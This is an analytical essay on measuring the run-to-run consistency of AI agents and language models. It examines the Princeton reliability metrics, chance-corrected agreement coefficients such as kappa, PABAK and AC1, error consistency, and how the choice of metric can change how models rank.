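The most thorough attempt to measure consistency separately from capability is the study by Rabanser and colleagues, a team at Princeton University. They borrowed their approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers treat a system's reliability as something to measure in its own right. Their twelve metrics cover four dimensions:

- consistency, or repeatable behaviour under the same conditions
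- robustness to rewording, tool failures and changes in data formats
- predictability, or whether the agent's confidence matches its results
- safety, meaning how often an agent breaks rules and how serious the results are

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The oldest was Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Every model attempted each task five times on two benchmarks:

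- GAIA has 165 tasks that people find fairly simple but that require several steps, such as browsing the web, reading files and running code. The answer has to match a short reference answer, apart from small differences in formatting.
- τ-bench simulates customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows the company's policies and changes a database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. Since earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, the researchers used only the other 26.

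They set the temperature to 0 for the models without reasoning and ran the reasoning models at their providers' defaults.

#### Outcomes, paths and costs

Outcome consistency averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each one.

One version of trajectory consistency compares how often each type of action occurs in an agent's runs, and another compares the order of the actions. Suppose the shop's agent looks up the order, checks the policy and denies the refund in one run, and in the next run checks the policy before it looks up the order. Both runs contain the same actions, so the first version gives 1. Two of the three positions differ, so the second gives 1/3.

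Resource consistency measures how much the time, cost and number of calls vary between runs. If they typically vary by half their average, the score is e^(−0.5), or 0.61. The researchers compute it only from successful runs, so that failures don't affect it. As with refusals, each model's score therefore comes from a different set of tasks.

The overall consistency score gives each of these three kinds a third of the weight.

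#### What they found

All the models had low outcome consistency, and it was the hardest consistency metric to do well on. The same team's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* at Princeton reports a large gap between the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in several attempts and the share that it solves every time. Mehta cites an older example in which GPT-4o succeeded in 60% of single attempts at τ-bench tasks, but succeeded eight times in a row only 25% of the time. That second figure would have been under 2% if every attempt at every task had an independent 60% chance of success, and 60% if the model had always solved the same tasks. It fell in between because GPT-4o solved some tasks reliably and others only sometimes.

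Agents were more consistent from run to run in the types of action they chose than in the order they took them. Costs varied most on GAIA, where web pages and search results can lead an agent to take different steps.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger models from the same family, although calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with size. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, but not significantly more consistent on τ-bench.

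The result about size has at least two other possible explanations. The first is temperature. The five models the paper classes as efficient, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are not in its reasoning category, so they should have run at temperature 0. The larger models include many reasoning models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which kept their default sampling. Some of the extra variation in the larger models may therefore come from sampling. The second is the formula for outcome consistency.

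### What accuracy does to the Princeton score

The formula treats success and failure alike, so an agent earns the same credit for reliable failure as for reliable success. Four imaginary agents, each with ten tasks, show what this does to a comparison:

| Agent | Success rate on each task | Overall accuracy | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 100% on six tasks, 0% on four | 60% | 1.00 |
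| Gambler | 60% on all ten | 60% | 0.04 |
| Strong | 90% on all ten | 90% | 0.64 |
| Weak | 10% on all ten | 10% | 0.64 |

The formula works as intended in the first two rows. The specialist and the gambler are equally accurate, but the shop could give the specialist the six tasks it always completes and keep the other four for its staff, whereas nobody could predict which requests the gambler would get wrong.

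The last two rows show that high or low accuracy can by itself raise an agent's consistency score. Like the gambler, the strong agent has no task on which it always succeeds, but it scores 0.64 because of its accuracy. The weak agent gets the same score because it nearly always fails.

#### A floor set by accuracy

The average of several squares can never be smaller than the square of their average. If a is the agent's accuracy over all tasks, its outcome consistency is therefore at least (2a − 1)². The exact relation is

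outcome consistency = (2a − 1)² + 4V

where V is the variance of the success rates between tasks, a measure of how much they differ. For the gambler, V is 0 because all the rates are 60%. For the specialist, V is 0.24, and 0.04 + 4 × 0.24 gives 1.

The floor depends heavily on accuracy:

| Accuracy | Lowest possible score | Range left for differences in consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or 10% | 0.64 | 0.36 |
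| 80% or 20% | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 60% or 40% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 |

An agent with 90% accuracy can't have a consistency score below 0.64, while one with 60% accuracy can score as low as 0.04. A small model that solves 20% of the tasks also has a higher minimum score than a large one that solves 60%. This alone could make small models that fail most of the tasks look as consistent as much better models. A reader would need each model's accuracy alongside its consistency score to tell whether this happened.

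The same formula may explain a result that surprised Rabanser and colleagues. On GAIA, which has three levels of difficulty, some models became more consistent on harder tasks and others became less so. One might expect consistency to be high on easy tasks, low on medium ones and high again on hard ones, as agents go from reliable success to reliable failure. A strong model whose success rate falls from 95% to 60% covers only the first half of that pattern, and its score would drop from 0.81 to 0.04. A weak model whose success rate falls from 50% to 5% covers only the second half, and its score would rise from 0 to 0.81. The researchers also suspect that the models that became more consistent did so because they failed reliably.

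A useful side effect is that an agent that always gives the right answer has an outcome consistency of 1 even if the benchmark's answer key is wrong and every attempt is marked as a failure. Accuracy was clearly higher on the 26 airline tasks with no known errors than on the full set, but consistency was not reliably higher.

#### A bonus from having few runs

The formula uses the true success rate, but researchers can only estimate it from a few runs. A coin flip has a true score of 0, but it can't succeed exactly half the time in five runs. Of the 32 equally likely sequences of successes and failures, 2 are unanimous and score 1, 10 split four to one and score 0.36, and 20 split three to two and score 0.04. The average estimated score is 0.20.

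Estimating a task's score from K runs raises its expected value above the true score by 4p(1 − p)/K, where p is the agent's success rate. The increase is largest for an agent that succeeds half the time and zero for one that always gets the same result. With five runs, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.71 on average instead of 0.64, and one that succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.23 instead of 0.04. This shrinks the gap between them by a fifth, from 0.60 to 0.48.

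The number of runs matters when a reader compares scores from different studies, because a coin flip would score 0.20 with five runs and 0.10 with ten. It does not change the expected order of two models as long as both have the same number of runs.

The small number of tasks also makes the score imprecise. Suppose an agent's five runs all have the same outcome on half of the 26 τ-bench tasks, and the remaining tasks are evenly divided between four-to-one and three-to-two splits. Its outcome consistency is 0.60, with a standard error of about 0.08, so a difference of 0.1 between two such agents could easily be due to chance.

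### The mistake in the first preprint

The first preprint of the study gave a different formula for outcome consistency. It divided the variance between runs by p(1 − p), which the researchers described as the largest possible variance at success rate p, and subtracted the result from 1. They intended this to separate consistency from capability by comparing each agent only with others that succeed equally often.

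On a single task with only two outcomes, consistency can't be separated from capability by dividing the actual variance by the largest variance possible at the model's success rate, p. The variance of a series of successes and failures depends only on how many there are of each, so both variances equal p(1 − p) and their ratio is always 1.

Take an agent that succeeds in four of five runs. The success rate is 0.8, and p(1 − p) is 0.16. The usual estimate of variance from a sample multiplies this by K/(K − 1), or 5/4, which gives 0.20. The ratio is 0.20/0.16, or 1.25, and the score is 1 − 1.25, or −0.25. With three successes, p(1 − p) is 0.24, the sample variance is 0.30 and the ratio is again 1.25. Every task without a unanimous result gets −1/(K − 1), however its runs are split:

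| Successes in five runs | Printed formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | -0.25 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | -0.25 | 0.04 |

(A tiny constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero when all the runs agree.)

The printed formula's average over a benchmark depends only on the share of tasks where every run has the same outcome. With five runs, the score is 1.25 times that share, minus 0.25. An agent that nearly always succeeds but fails one run of a task would get the same score on that task as an agent whose runs split almost evenly between success and failure.

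The corrected formula divides by 0.25, the largest variance possible at any success rate, so four successes and three again get different scores. However, it no longer compares models at an equal success rate, which the first version was meant to do, so a model's accuracy sets a minimum for its corrected score.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge a mistake in the calculation as stated in the preprint, but this leaves open whether their code contained the same mistake. The main conclusions did not change. Both versions report that outcome consistency was low for all models and that smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. It is harder to tell whether any model's score changed, because the paper shows individual scores only in charts and the selection of models also changed. Of the 14 models in the earlier version, 9 remain among the current 15.

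### Is reliability just capability under another name?

Even if a perfect agent would also be perfectly reliable, Rabanser and colleagues argue that making current agents more capable does not necessarily make them more reliable. They note that a capable agent can be unreliable, while a weaker one can be dependable on the tasks it can do. Over the 24 months of releases they studied, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench, which has a fixed set of tools, and barely at all on GAIA. If reliability were the same thing as capability, it should have risen with accuracy on both benchmarks.

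This answers the practical version of the objection well. A company can't assume that a more accurate agent will be more reliable, so it has to measure both. The evidence is weaker on whether consistency itself is independent of capability. Overall reliability is an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, so a slow rise in the average could come from any of the three.

A weak correlation between outcome consistency and accuracy would not show that consistency is separate from capability. Suppose three agents succeed on 10%, 50% and 90% of attempts at every task. Their consistency scores are 0.64, 0 and 0.64, so the linear correlation between accuracy and consistency is zero, even though accuracy determines the consistency score. A better test is whether agents with the same accuracy have different consistency scores.

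The study's robustness metrics adjust for capability in another way. They divide an agent's accuracy under changed conditions, such as reworded instructions, by its normal accuracy, and cap the ratio at 1. An agent that falls from 90% to 80% scores 0.89, and one that falls from 30% to 20% scores 0.67, even though both lost 10 points. The second agent is less robust only if losses should be measured as a proportion of normal accuracy rather than in points, and that can't be determined from the data.

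### Matching tasks by difficulty

Models of different strength can be compared on tasks of similar difficulty, as Mehta did with his three groups and Rabanser and colleagues did with GAIA's three levels. This prevents a test made up mostly of easy tasks from hiding the results on hard ones, but it doesn't control for several other differences between the models.

Matching by difficulty gives the models the same tasks but does not make them equally accurate. On GAIA's hardest level, the accuracy gap between the best and weakest models was much wider than on the easier levels. A strong model might solve half of those tasks and a weak one almost none. The weak model would then score higher on outcome consistency because it fails almost every time.

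Difficulty also means different things for different models. GAIA's levels reflect how many steps and tools a task requires, but a task at any level that needs a spreadsheet might be easy for a model that writes code well and impossible for another. Mehta's groups come from the models' own results, so they avoid this problem on average. However, a question that two models always get right and two always get wrong would count as medium, even though it isn't of medium difficulty for any of the four.

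Small groups are also a problem. Mehta had 132 easy questions but only 32 medium ones. After he split these by how consistently each model answered them, some comparisons were between as few as 6 questions with consistent answers and 10 with varied answers.

### Comparing models at equal accuracy

Alternatively, a researcher can compare only models with about the same overall accuracy, as with the specialist and the gambler. This is the fairest use of the score because the models then have the same floor, and any difference in outcome consistency comes from V, the variance of the success rates between tasks.

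V depends on the test as well as on the model. Every agent scores 1 if half the tasks are trivial and half are impossible, but close to 0 if all the tasks are at the edge of what the agents can do. Two equally accurate models may also differ in which tasks are easy for them, so a researcher could change which model looks more consistent by choosing other tasks.

Whether two models are equally accurate is also uncertain. In *SCORE* (2025), Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina tested models repeatedly on the same benchmarks under varied conditions and reported consistency alongside accuracy. Rewording the prompts for MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, changed a model's accuracy by up to 10%, so two models that score the same with one wording may score differently with another. Models with the same accuracy may also lose marks for different reasons. One may make arithmetic errors,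 while the other calculates correctly but refuses some questions or formats its answers badly.

Matching models by success rate on each task, and not only on average, would remove the effect of their different strengths. But outcome consistency depends only on the success rate, so models matched this way would have the same score on every task, and the metric could not distinguish them.

Other kinds of consistency can still differ. Suppose the shop asks two agents to calculate a partial refund, and both get it wrong five times. If one gives the same wrong amount every time and the other gives five different amounts, both have an outcome consistency of 1, but pairwise agreement on the amount is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The order of their actions and the cost of their runs can differ too. Capability can also affect these measures, since an agent that gives up after one step will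 have a short and very consistent path.

Five runs are also too few to match agents precisely. An agent with a 20% chance of success on a task will fail all five runs about a third of the time, so a set of tasks that both agents "always fail" will include some that one of them can sometimes do. On those tasks, an agent's answers may vary because it is close to the right one. More runs would reveal some of these tasks, and a researcher could use one set of runs to pick the tasks and another to compute the consistency score.

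## Which corrections put scores on a common scale?

Models that answer at random do not all get the same consistency score, because the score depends on how many answers they pick from. Chance correction tries to give them all the same zero. It subtracts the agreement that chance would produce and divides by the largest value the difference could have:

corrected score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

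The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative if the runs agree less often than chance predicts. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that many agreement measures have this form, and that the expected agreement depends on a model of chance. Researchers have to choose the model of chance, and their choice can determine which of two language models looks more consistent.

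### Two ways to define chance

The simplest correction uses a fixed baseline, which assumes that a model with no settled answer is equally likely to pick any of the k options, so the expected agreement is 1/k. The baseline depends only on the test, so it is the same for every model. For yes-or-no questions, statisticians call the corrected score PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa). *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) notes that PABAK depends only on the observed agreement.

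The alternative is to estimate the baseline from the model's own mix of answers. This assumes that a model without settled answers would still give each answer as often as it does now, but regardless of the question. If the shop's model denies a share p of refund requests and approves the rest, the baseline is p² + (1 − p)², the probability that two unrelated decisions agree.

Statisticians developed several versions of this correction for human raters. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* explains that Cohen's κ (kappa) keeps each rater's mix of answers separate, while Scott's π pools the two. Pooling makes more sense for repeated runs of one model, because nothing distinguishes the first run from the second. Fleiss' κ extends the pooled version to more than two raters. Krippendorff's α also handles missing answers, and it can weight disagreements by size,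 so that 4 against 5 on a five-point scale counts less than 1 against 5.

### The same agreement with different corrected scores

Suppose two models, Strict and Even, each decide the same 100 refund requests twice. Each model repeats its first decision on 82 of them.

| | Strict | Even |
|---|---|---|
| Denied both times | 81 | 41 |
| Approved both times | 1 | 41 |
| Denied once, approved once | 18 | 18 |
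| Share of decisions that are denials | 90% | 50% |
| Observed agreement | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Corrected with a fixed baseline of 1/2 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Corrected with the model's own mix | 0 | 0.64 |

Strict denies 90% of the time, so its answers would agree by chance at a rate of 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. The researcher observed exactly that rate, so Strict's corrected score is 0. Even's answers would agree by chance at a rate of 0.50, so its corrected score is (0.82 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.64.

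*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ as a rate of copying. If two raters have the same mix of answers, κ is the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other to produce their observed agreement, drawing the rest at random from the mix. Even's second run looks as if it copied 64% of its decisions from the first, while Strict's looks as if it copied none.

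If the 18 mixed cases split evenly, Strict approved 10 requests in its first run and repeated only one of those approvals in the second, while Even repeated 41 of its 50. Approving a random 10% of requests in each run would, on average, give the same result as Strict.

A score corrected with the model's own mix therefore measures how far the request determines the decision, which is narrower than repeatability. For yes-or-no decisions, the score equals V/[p(1 − p)], apart from sampling error, where p is the overall probability of approval and V is the variance in that probability between requests. Strict's probability of approval is about 10% for every request, so V and the score are both close to 0.

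### What if "no" is usually right?

The main objection to this correction is that it can penalise correct behaviour. If 90 of the 100 customers missed the deadline, a model may be right to deny 90% of requests, but the correction still attributes much of the resulting agreement to chance.

Take a model that makes the right decision 95% of the time on every request, with its mistakes falling at random. Only the test changes in this table:

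| Requests that deserve a denial | Observed agreement | Expected from the model's mix | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.905 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.905 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 99% | 0.905 | 0.89 | 0.14 |

The model is equally reliable in all three rows, but its score falls from 0.81 to 0.14. Scores from tests with different shares of "no" answers are therefore not comparable.

The correction can also give odd results on a single test. A model that denies 99 of 100 requests in both runs and gives different answers to the other has an agreement of 0.99 but a corrected score just below 0. The model Even gives different answers to 18 requests and scores 0.64.

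Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low κ the kappa paradox. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, and the study reports a κ of 0.00 for both. But if both raters give every item the same label, the formula divides 0 by 0. *Whose Safety?* (2026) calls κ undefined in that case and reports raw agreement and another coefficient instead.

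Safety tests are especially prone to the paradox because the behaviour researchers look for is often rare. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw percentage agreement alongside κ and α because its judges answered "no" almost every time in some settings.

A low corrected score can still be informative. If only one request in 100 deserves approval, the test contains hardly any evidence about whether the model can tell that request from the others, and a score near 0 reflects this. The score is misleading only if someone reads it as the probability that the model will repeat its decision.

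### Replies to the objection

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed a coefficient called AC1 to avoid the paradox. It uses the same correction formula with a different expected agreement. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives this as

expected agreement = Σ π_k(1 − π_k) / (K − 1)

where π_k is the share of answers that are k, and K is the number of options. For Strict this is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18, so its AC1 is (0.82 − 0.18)/0.82, or 0.78. Even's expected agreement is still 0.50 and its AC1 is 0.64. Strict now scores higher than Even, whereas it scored lower on κ and the same with a fixed baseline.

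AC1's chance term depends on the mix of answers, although *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* describes it as independent of that mix. As the mix becomes more lopsided, AC1's expected agreement falls, while κ's rises. A falling chance term makes sense for a rater who usually knows the answer and guesses only on hard items, because a lopsided mix then suggests that guesses are rare. It makes less sense for a model that ignores the question. Strict's AC1 would still be 0.78 if it had chosen each answer by rolling a ten-sided die.

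*Multi-Label Agreement* cites a 2023 paper by Vach and Gerke, who argue that replacing κ with AC1 changes the underlying model instead of correcting the same measurement. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* states that AC1 and κ values are not comparable and warns against applying κ's usual verbal labels, such as "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80, to AC1.

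A fixed baseline avoids the paradox more simply, but it ignores how common each answer is. *Navigating the Spectrum*, a study of AI findings in chest X-rays, objects to PABAK on these grounds. Most diseases are rare, so scoring them as if they occurred half the time discards information.

Researchers can also balance the test so that half the requests deserve a denial. An accurate model then gives each answer about half the time, and all three methods give an expected agreement of about 0.50. Any remaining imbalance in a model's answers comes from the model rather than the test. However, 90% of the shop's real requests might be late, in which case a balanced test would not reflect the shop's workload. Balancing may also be impossible for rare misbehaviour if researchers cannot find enough prompts that provoke it.

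The remedy that needs the fewest assumptions is to report how often a model repeats each answer. Strict repeats 90% of its denials but only 10% of its approvals, and Even repeats 82% of both. These figures show the shop that Strict's denials are steadier than Even's and its approvals are close to arbitrary. The shop couldn't learn this from a single corrected score.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that multiple-choice options can appear in any order, so "B" is not a category in the way that "deny" is. A baseline based on how often a model picks "B" corrects for the model's preference for a position on the list, but doesn't account for what the options say.

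### Can a model recognise its own work?

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) used fixed baselines in one of the larger comparisons of consistency between models. It tested whether a model applies a concept the same way when producing something and when judging what it produced. The ten models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek Chat and Mistral Large.

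Each model first named the concept behind a benchmark question, such as "Bayes' rule". It then generated something that depended on the concept, and in a new prompt it judged its own output. The questions came from five benchmarks covering general reasoning, medicine, finance and professional work. In total there were 491 concepts and 3,951 trials across 12 tests of three kinds:

- In two tests, the model edits a multiple-choice question and then answers it. For example, it rewrites the question so that "none of the above" is correct, and the researchers check whether it picks that option.
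- In four tests, the model writes an answer with a good, incomplete or deliberately wrong explanation, then judges the result.
- In six tests, the model writes examples or properties of a concept, then checks them.

In one failure, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line on a football pitch and listed its attributes, then denied that the example had all of them.

The baseline is 1/5 for the "none of the above" test, 1/4 for the other multiple-choice test and 1/2 for the ten tests with yes-or-no judgements. These are some of the results for Claude Opus 4.5 (the raw values for the two multiple-choice tests are calculated back from the corrected ones):

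| Test | Baseline | Raw agreement | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the Above | 1/5 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Previous Answer (multiple choice) | 1/4 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Right for Wrong Reason | 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| List True Examples | 1/2 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Wrong for Wrong Reason | 1/2 | 0.74 | 0.47 |

The correction changes which tests look hard for the model. Previous Answer has the second-lowest raw agreement of the five tests but ties for the highest corrected score.

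Averaged over the models, raw agreement ranged from 0.46 (-0.08 after correction) on the test with incomplete explanations to 0.96 (0.91 after correction) on a test where the model lists some wrong attributes. A negative score can reflect a systematic tendency rather than erratic behaviour. Mistral Large, for example, recognised its own invalid examples only 28% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, for a corrected score of -0.44.

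#### Does the correction change the order of the models?

Correcting for the baseline can't change the order of the models on any single test, because all ten models have the same baseline and the formula only shifts and stretches the scale. It can change the order when researchers average over several tests, because a raw lead of 0.10 becomes 0.20 on a yes-or-no test but 0.125 on None of the Above. Suppose one model leads by 0.10 on None of the Above and a second leads by 0.07 on a yes-or-no test. The first has the higher raw average, but after correction the leads are 0.125 and 0.14, so the second is ahead. Since ten of the 12 tests share the baseline of 1/2, only models with similar averages are likely to swap places.

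A fixed baseline also doesn't correct for a model's answering habits. In several of the tests, including those that ask for invalid examples or wrong attributes, the consistent judgement is always "yes", so a model that approves everything would score a perfect 1. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that separating this readiness to approve from consistency needs more work. A baseline calculated from the model's own mix of answers wouldn't help, because a careful "yes" and a habitual one would still get the same score. Researchers would need to include outputs for which the consistent judgement is "no".

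The models were not scored on identical items either, because the study left out questions for which a model named no usable concept (15% of cases at that stage), answered the original multiple-choice question incorrectly (13%) or refused to write the requested explanation (8%). Correcting for chance does not compensate for this selection.

Individual results seem fairly stable across repeat runs. When the researchers ran 200 trials five times each, an average of 92% of runs matched the trial's most common result. The average was 83% for Mistral Large and 96% for Claude Opus 4.5.

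#### Consistency and medical mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig also compared the corrected scores with 215 medical mistakes that physicians had validated. More self-consistent models reproduced more of these mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy on medical exam questions. The researchers call this the consistency dilemma.

Consistency and mistakes were significantly linked across 440 combinations of model and medical concept, after accounting for correlation between results from the same model (p = 0.036). Within a model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66), so the evidence for the link comes from differences between models. With at most ten models, another trait that differs between them could easily produce the pattern.

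The link also became much weaker without the test on incomplete explanations. A model scores well on that test by writing an incomplete explanation and then endorsing the result. Many of the medical mistakes are also omissions, such as a missing safety warning, so part of the dilemma may come from how that test is scored.

### Removing the agreement that accuracy produces

Two accurate systems agree often simply because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, developed error consistency to remove this effect when comparing image-recognition systems with people. They record only whether each answer is right or wrong, and count how often two systems are both right or both wrong. If the systems have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and make unrelated errors, this should happen with probability

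p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The chance-correction formula gives a score of 0 when the two systems' errors are unrelated and 1 when both systems fail on exactly the same items. For example, two systems with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors agree on 82% of items but score 0.

The same method works for two runs of one model. With accuracy a, and V again the variance of the success rates between tasks, the score is V/[a(1 − a)]. Here it is for the four imaginary agents used earlier to examine the Princeton team's score:

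| Agent | Success rate on each task | Princeton outcome consistency | Error consistency between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 100% on six tasks, 0% on four | 1.00 | 1 |
| Gambler | 60% on all ten | 0.04 | 0 |
| Strong | 90% on all ten | 0.64 | 0 |
| Weak | 10% on all ten | 0.64 | 0 |

The correction removes the minimum that accuracy imposed on the Princeton score. It uses accuracy over the whole benchmark, so it doesn't cancel itself out as the Princeton team's first formula did by dividing by the largest possible variance on each task separately. But it also gives the strong agent the same 0 as the gambler. That is right for someone who wants to know whether an agent's failures are predictable, since both fail at random, but it hides a large difference from someone who wants the job done the same way each time.

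#### Limits when accuracies differ

Error consistency is less dependable when two systems differ in accuracy. If one is right 95% of the time and the other 60%, one must be right and the other wrong on at least 35% of items, so the highest possible score is about 0.15, however similar their errors are. If one system is perfect and the other is not, the score is always 0.

Klein and colleagues recommend comparing models with a reference that is right on half the items. Under their copying model, the score then equals the share of responses copied from the reference, whatever the models' own accuracies. This is similar to balancing the refund requests. Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels over Symbols*, instead matched the accuracies of two kinds of neural network before comparing them with people. One kind had reached 93% to 99% accuracy and the other 70% to 81%, so they used versions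 of the stronger networks from earlier in training, when their accuracy was near 80%.

Accuracy and error consistency can rank models very differently. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 vision models on recognising objects from silhouettes. The two measures ranked 37% of model pairs in opposite orders. Of the 34 models more accurate than the human observers, only four matched the consistency between people. The limit on the score could explain part of this shortfall, since a model much more accurate than people can't have the same pattern of errors.

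The score is also noisy. Klein and colleagues found that even with 400 items, a 95% confidence interval spans about 0.2, and that many published differences between vision models were not statistically significant.

#### Different wrong answers

Like outcome consistency, error consistency records only right and wrong, so it counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues propose a score called CAPA that avoids this. It compares the probabilities that two models give to each option, and so counts different mistakes as disagreement. Its expected agreement is

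p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are now the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and k is the number of options. For two models at 60% on four-option questions, this gives 0.41, compared with 0.52 for error consistency.

Goel and colleagues designed CAPA to compare different models, but a researcher could apply it to runs of one model by giving the chosen option a probability of 1. CAPA's chance baseline assumes a model spreads its wrong answers evenly. Many questions have one tempting wrong option, and CAPA counts any agreement on it as more than chance.

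### Breaking down agreement on wrong answers

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined how much of a model's agreement on wrong answers a preference for particular wrong answers can explain. A model answers a question many times in a batch, and its most common answer is the consensus. They used only the batches with a wrong consensus and measured the modal share, which is the share of answers that match the consensus. They then divided the modal share by (1 − p)/(C − 1), the share each wrong option would get if the errors were evenly spread, where p is the model's accuracy and C is the number of options.

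They then simulated batches of independent answers under different assumptions about chance:

- Wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options.
- The model has a fixed preference among the wrong answers to each question, which the researchers estimated from other batches of the same question.
- That preference also varies from batch to batch.

For GPT-4.1, an even spread reproduced only 34% to 55% of the observed index. Fixed preferences reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and 59% to 78% on AIME, a mathematics competition without answer options. Letting the preference vary between batches raised the AIME figure above 100%.

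Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on five open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Fixed preferences reproduced nearly all the agreement on both benchmarks. The researchers say they can't tell whether the apparent difference between GPT-4.1 and the open models comes from the models or the procedures, because the GPT-4.1 answers came from a public dataset with no record of the temperature, while the open models all ran under one fixed procedure.

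Repeated answers to one prompt under constant settings should be independent, so fixed preferences should explain all of the agreement between them. They don't explain all of it for GPT-4.1, which may mean that something changed between batches, such as the prompt or the service.

The results also show a limit to chance correction. The fixed-preference simulation helps to explain agreement, but it is a poor baseline for measuring consistency. A consistency score should detect stable dispositions, including a model's tendency to give the same wrong answer whenever it sees a question. If a researcher subtracted the simulation's agreement as the "expected" agreement, the open models would score about 0, even on questions where they almost always repeat one mistake.

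### Scores that depend on a panel of models

Some scores place a model relative to a group, for example by rescaling results so that the least consistent model gets 0 and the most consistent gets 1. If three models have raw scores of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90, the middle one gets 0.33. Adding a fourth model with a raw score of 0.20 raises that rescaled score to 0.71, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed. This rescaling never changes the order of two models, but it makes scores from different groups impossible to compare.

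When the panel of models also defines the standard, changing the panel can change how the models rank. Suppose a score counts how often a model gives the panel's most common answer. Model A denies a borderline refund every time, and model B approves it every time. A matches the consensus if most of the panel denies the refund, but if the researcher adds enough versions of another model that approves it, B matches instead. Parikh's census of one-word answers also depends on the panel, since it scores answers by how rare they are among the other models.

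A single grader can also change the score for a whole panel. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners and three language models graded the same small set of 15 answers from a Thai bar exam. Krippendorff's α was 2.1 times as high for the models as for the people. Most of this apparent difference came from one examiner. Without that examiner, α for the other two was 0.76, within the range of 0.73 to 0.80 for pairs of models. Averaging agreement over pairs, instead of using one α for the panel, also reduced the ratio to 1.5.

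Publishing the panel's membership and keeping it fixed makes such scores comparable over time. Recalculating them while leaving out each member in turn, as the bar-exam study did, shows how much they depend on any one member.

### The corrections compared

The table compares the methods, including the preference baseline, which is better suited to explaining agreement than to scoring it.

| Correction | What it removes | What it assumes | When it misleads |
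|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline, including PABAK | Agreement due to the number of options | A model with no settled answer picks evenly among them | The model favours some answers out of habit, such as always saying "yes" |
| Model's own mix (κ, π, α) | Agreement due to favouring some answers overall | Chance answers follow the model's usual mix | One answer is correct for most items, or the behaviour is rare |
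| AC1 | Agreement due to occasional guessing | A lopsided mix means few guesses | The model gives a lopsided mix at random |
| Error consistency | Agreement due to accuracy | Chance errors are equally likely on every item | Accuracies differ widely, or the wrong answers differ |
| CAPA | Agreement due to accuracy and the number of wrong options | Chance errors are spread evenly over the wrong options | One wrong option is especially tempting |
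| Preference baseline | Agreement due to a stable preference among the wrong answers to each question | Answers are independent once that preference is known | A reader takes the remainder as the model's consistency |
| Panel-relative scaling | Differences in the overall level of scores between tests | The panel is a suitable and stable reference | Models join or leave, or one model family dominates |

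## When does the order of the models depend on the metric?

Which of two models ranks as more consistent can depend on the metric even when both run under the same settings, never refuse and answer in the same format. Suppose models A and B each handle the same ten refund requests five times, answering either "deny" or "approve" each time. Model A gives the same answer in all five runs on six requests and splits three to two on the other four. Model B does so on three requests and splits four to one on the other seven.

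| Score | Model A | Model B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity rate | 0.60 | 0.30 | A |
| Pairwise agreement | 0.76 | 0.72 | A |
| Modal share | 0.84 | 0.86 | B |

This is a ranking flip, meaning that changing the metric changes which of two models scores as more consistent. All three scores use the same 100 answers but differ in how they treat stray runs, which are runs whose answer differs from the model's most common answer to that request.

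Modal share depends on the total number of stray runs, however they are spread across requests. A has eight in its 50 runs and B has seven, so B scores higher. The unanimity rate depends only on how many requests have at least one stray run. A has four such requests and B has seven, so A scores higher. Pairwise agreement falls between these two metrics, because a second stray run on a request lowers it, but by less than the first.

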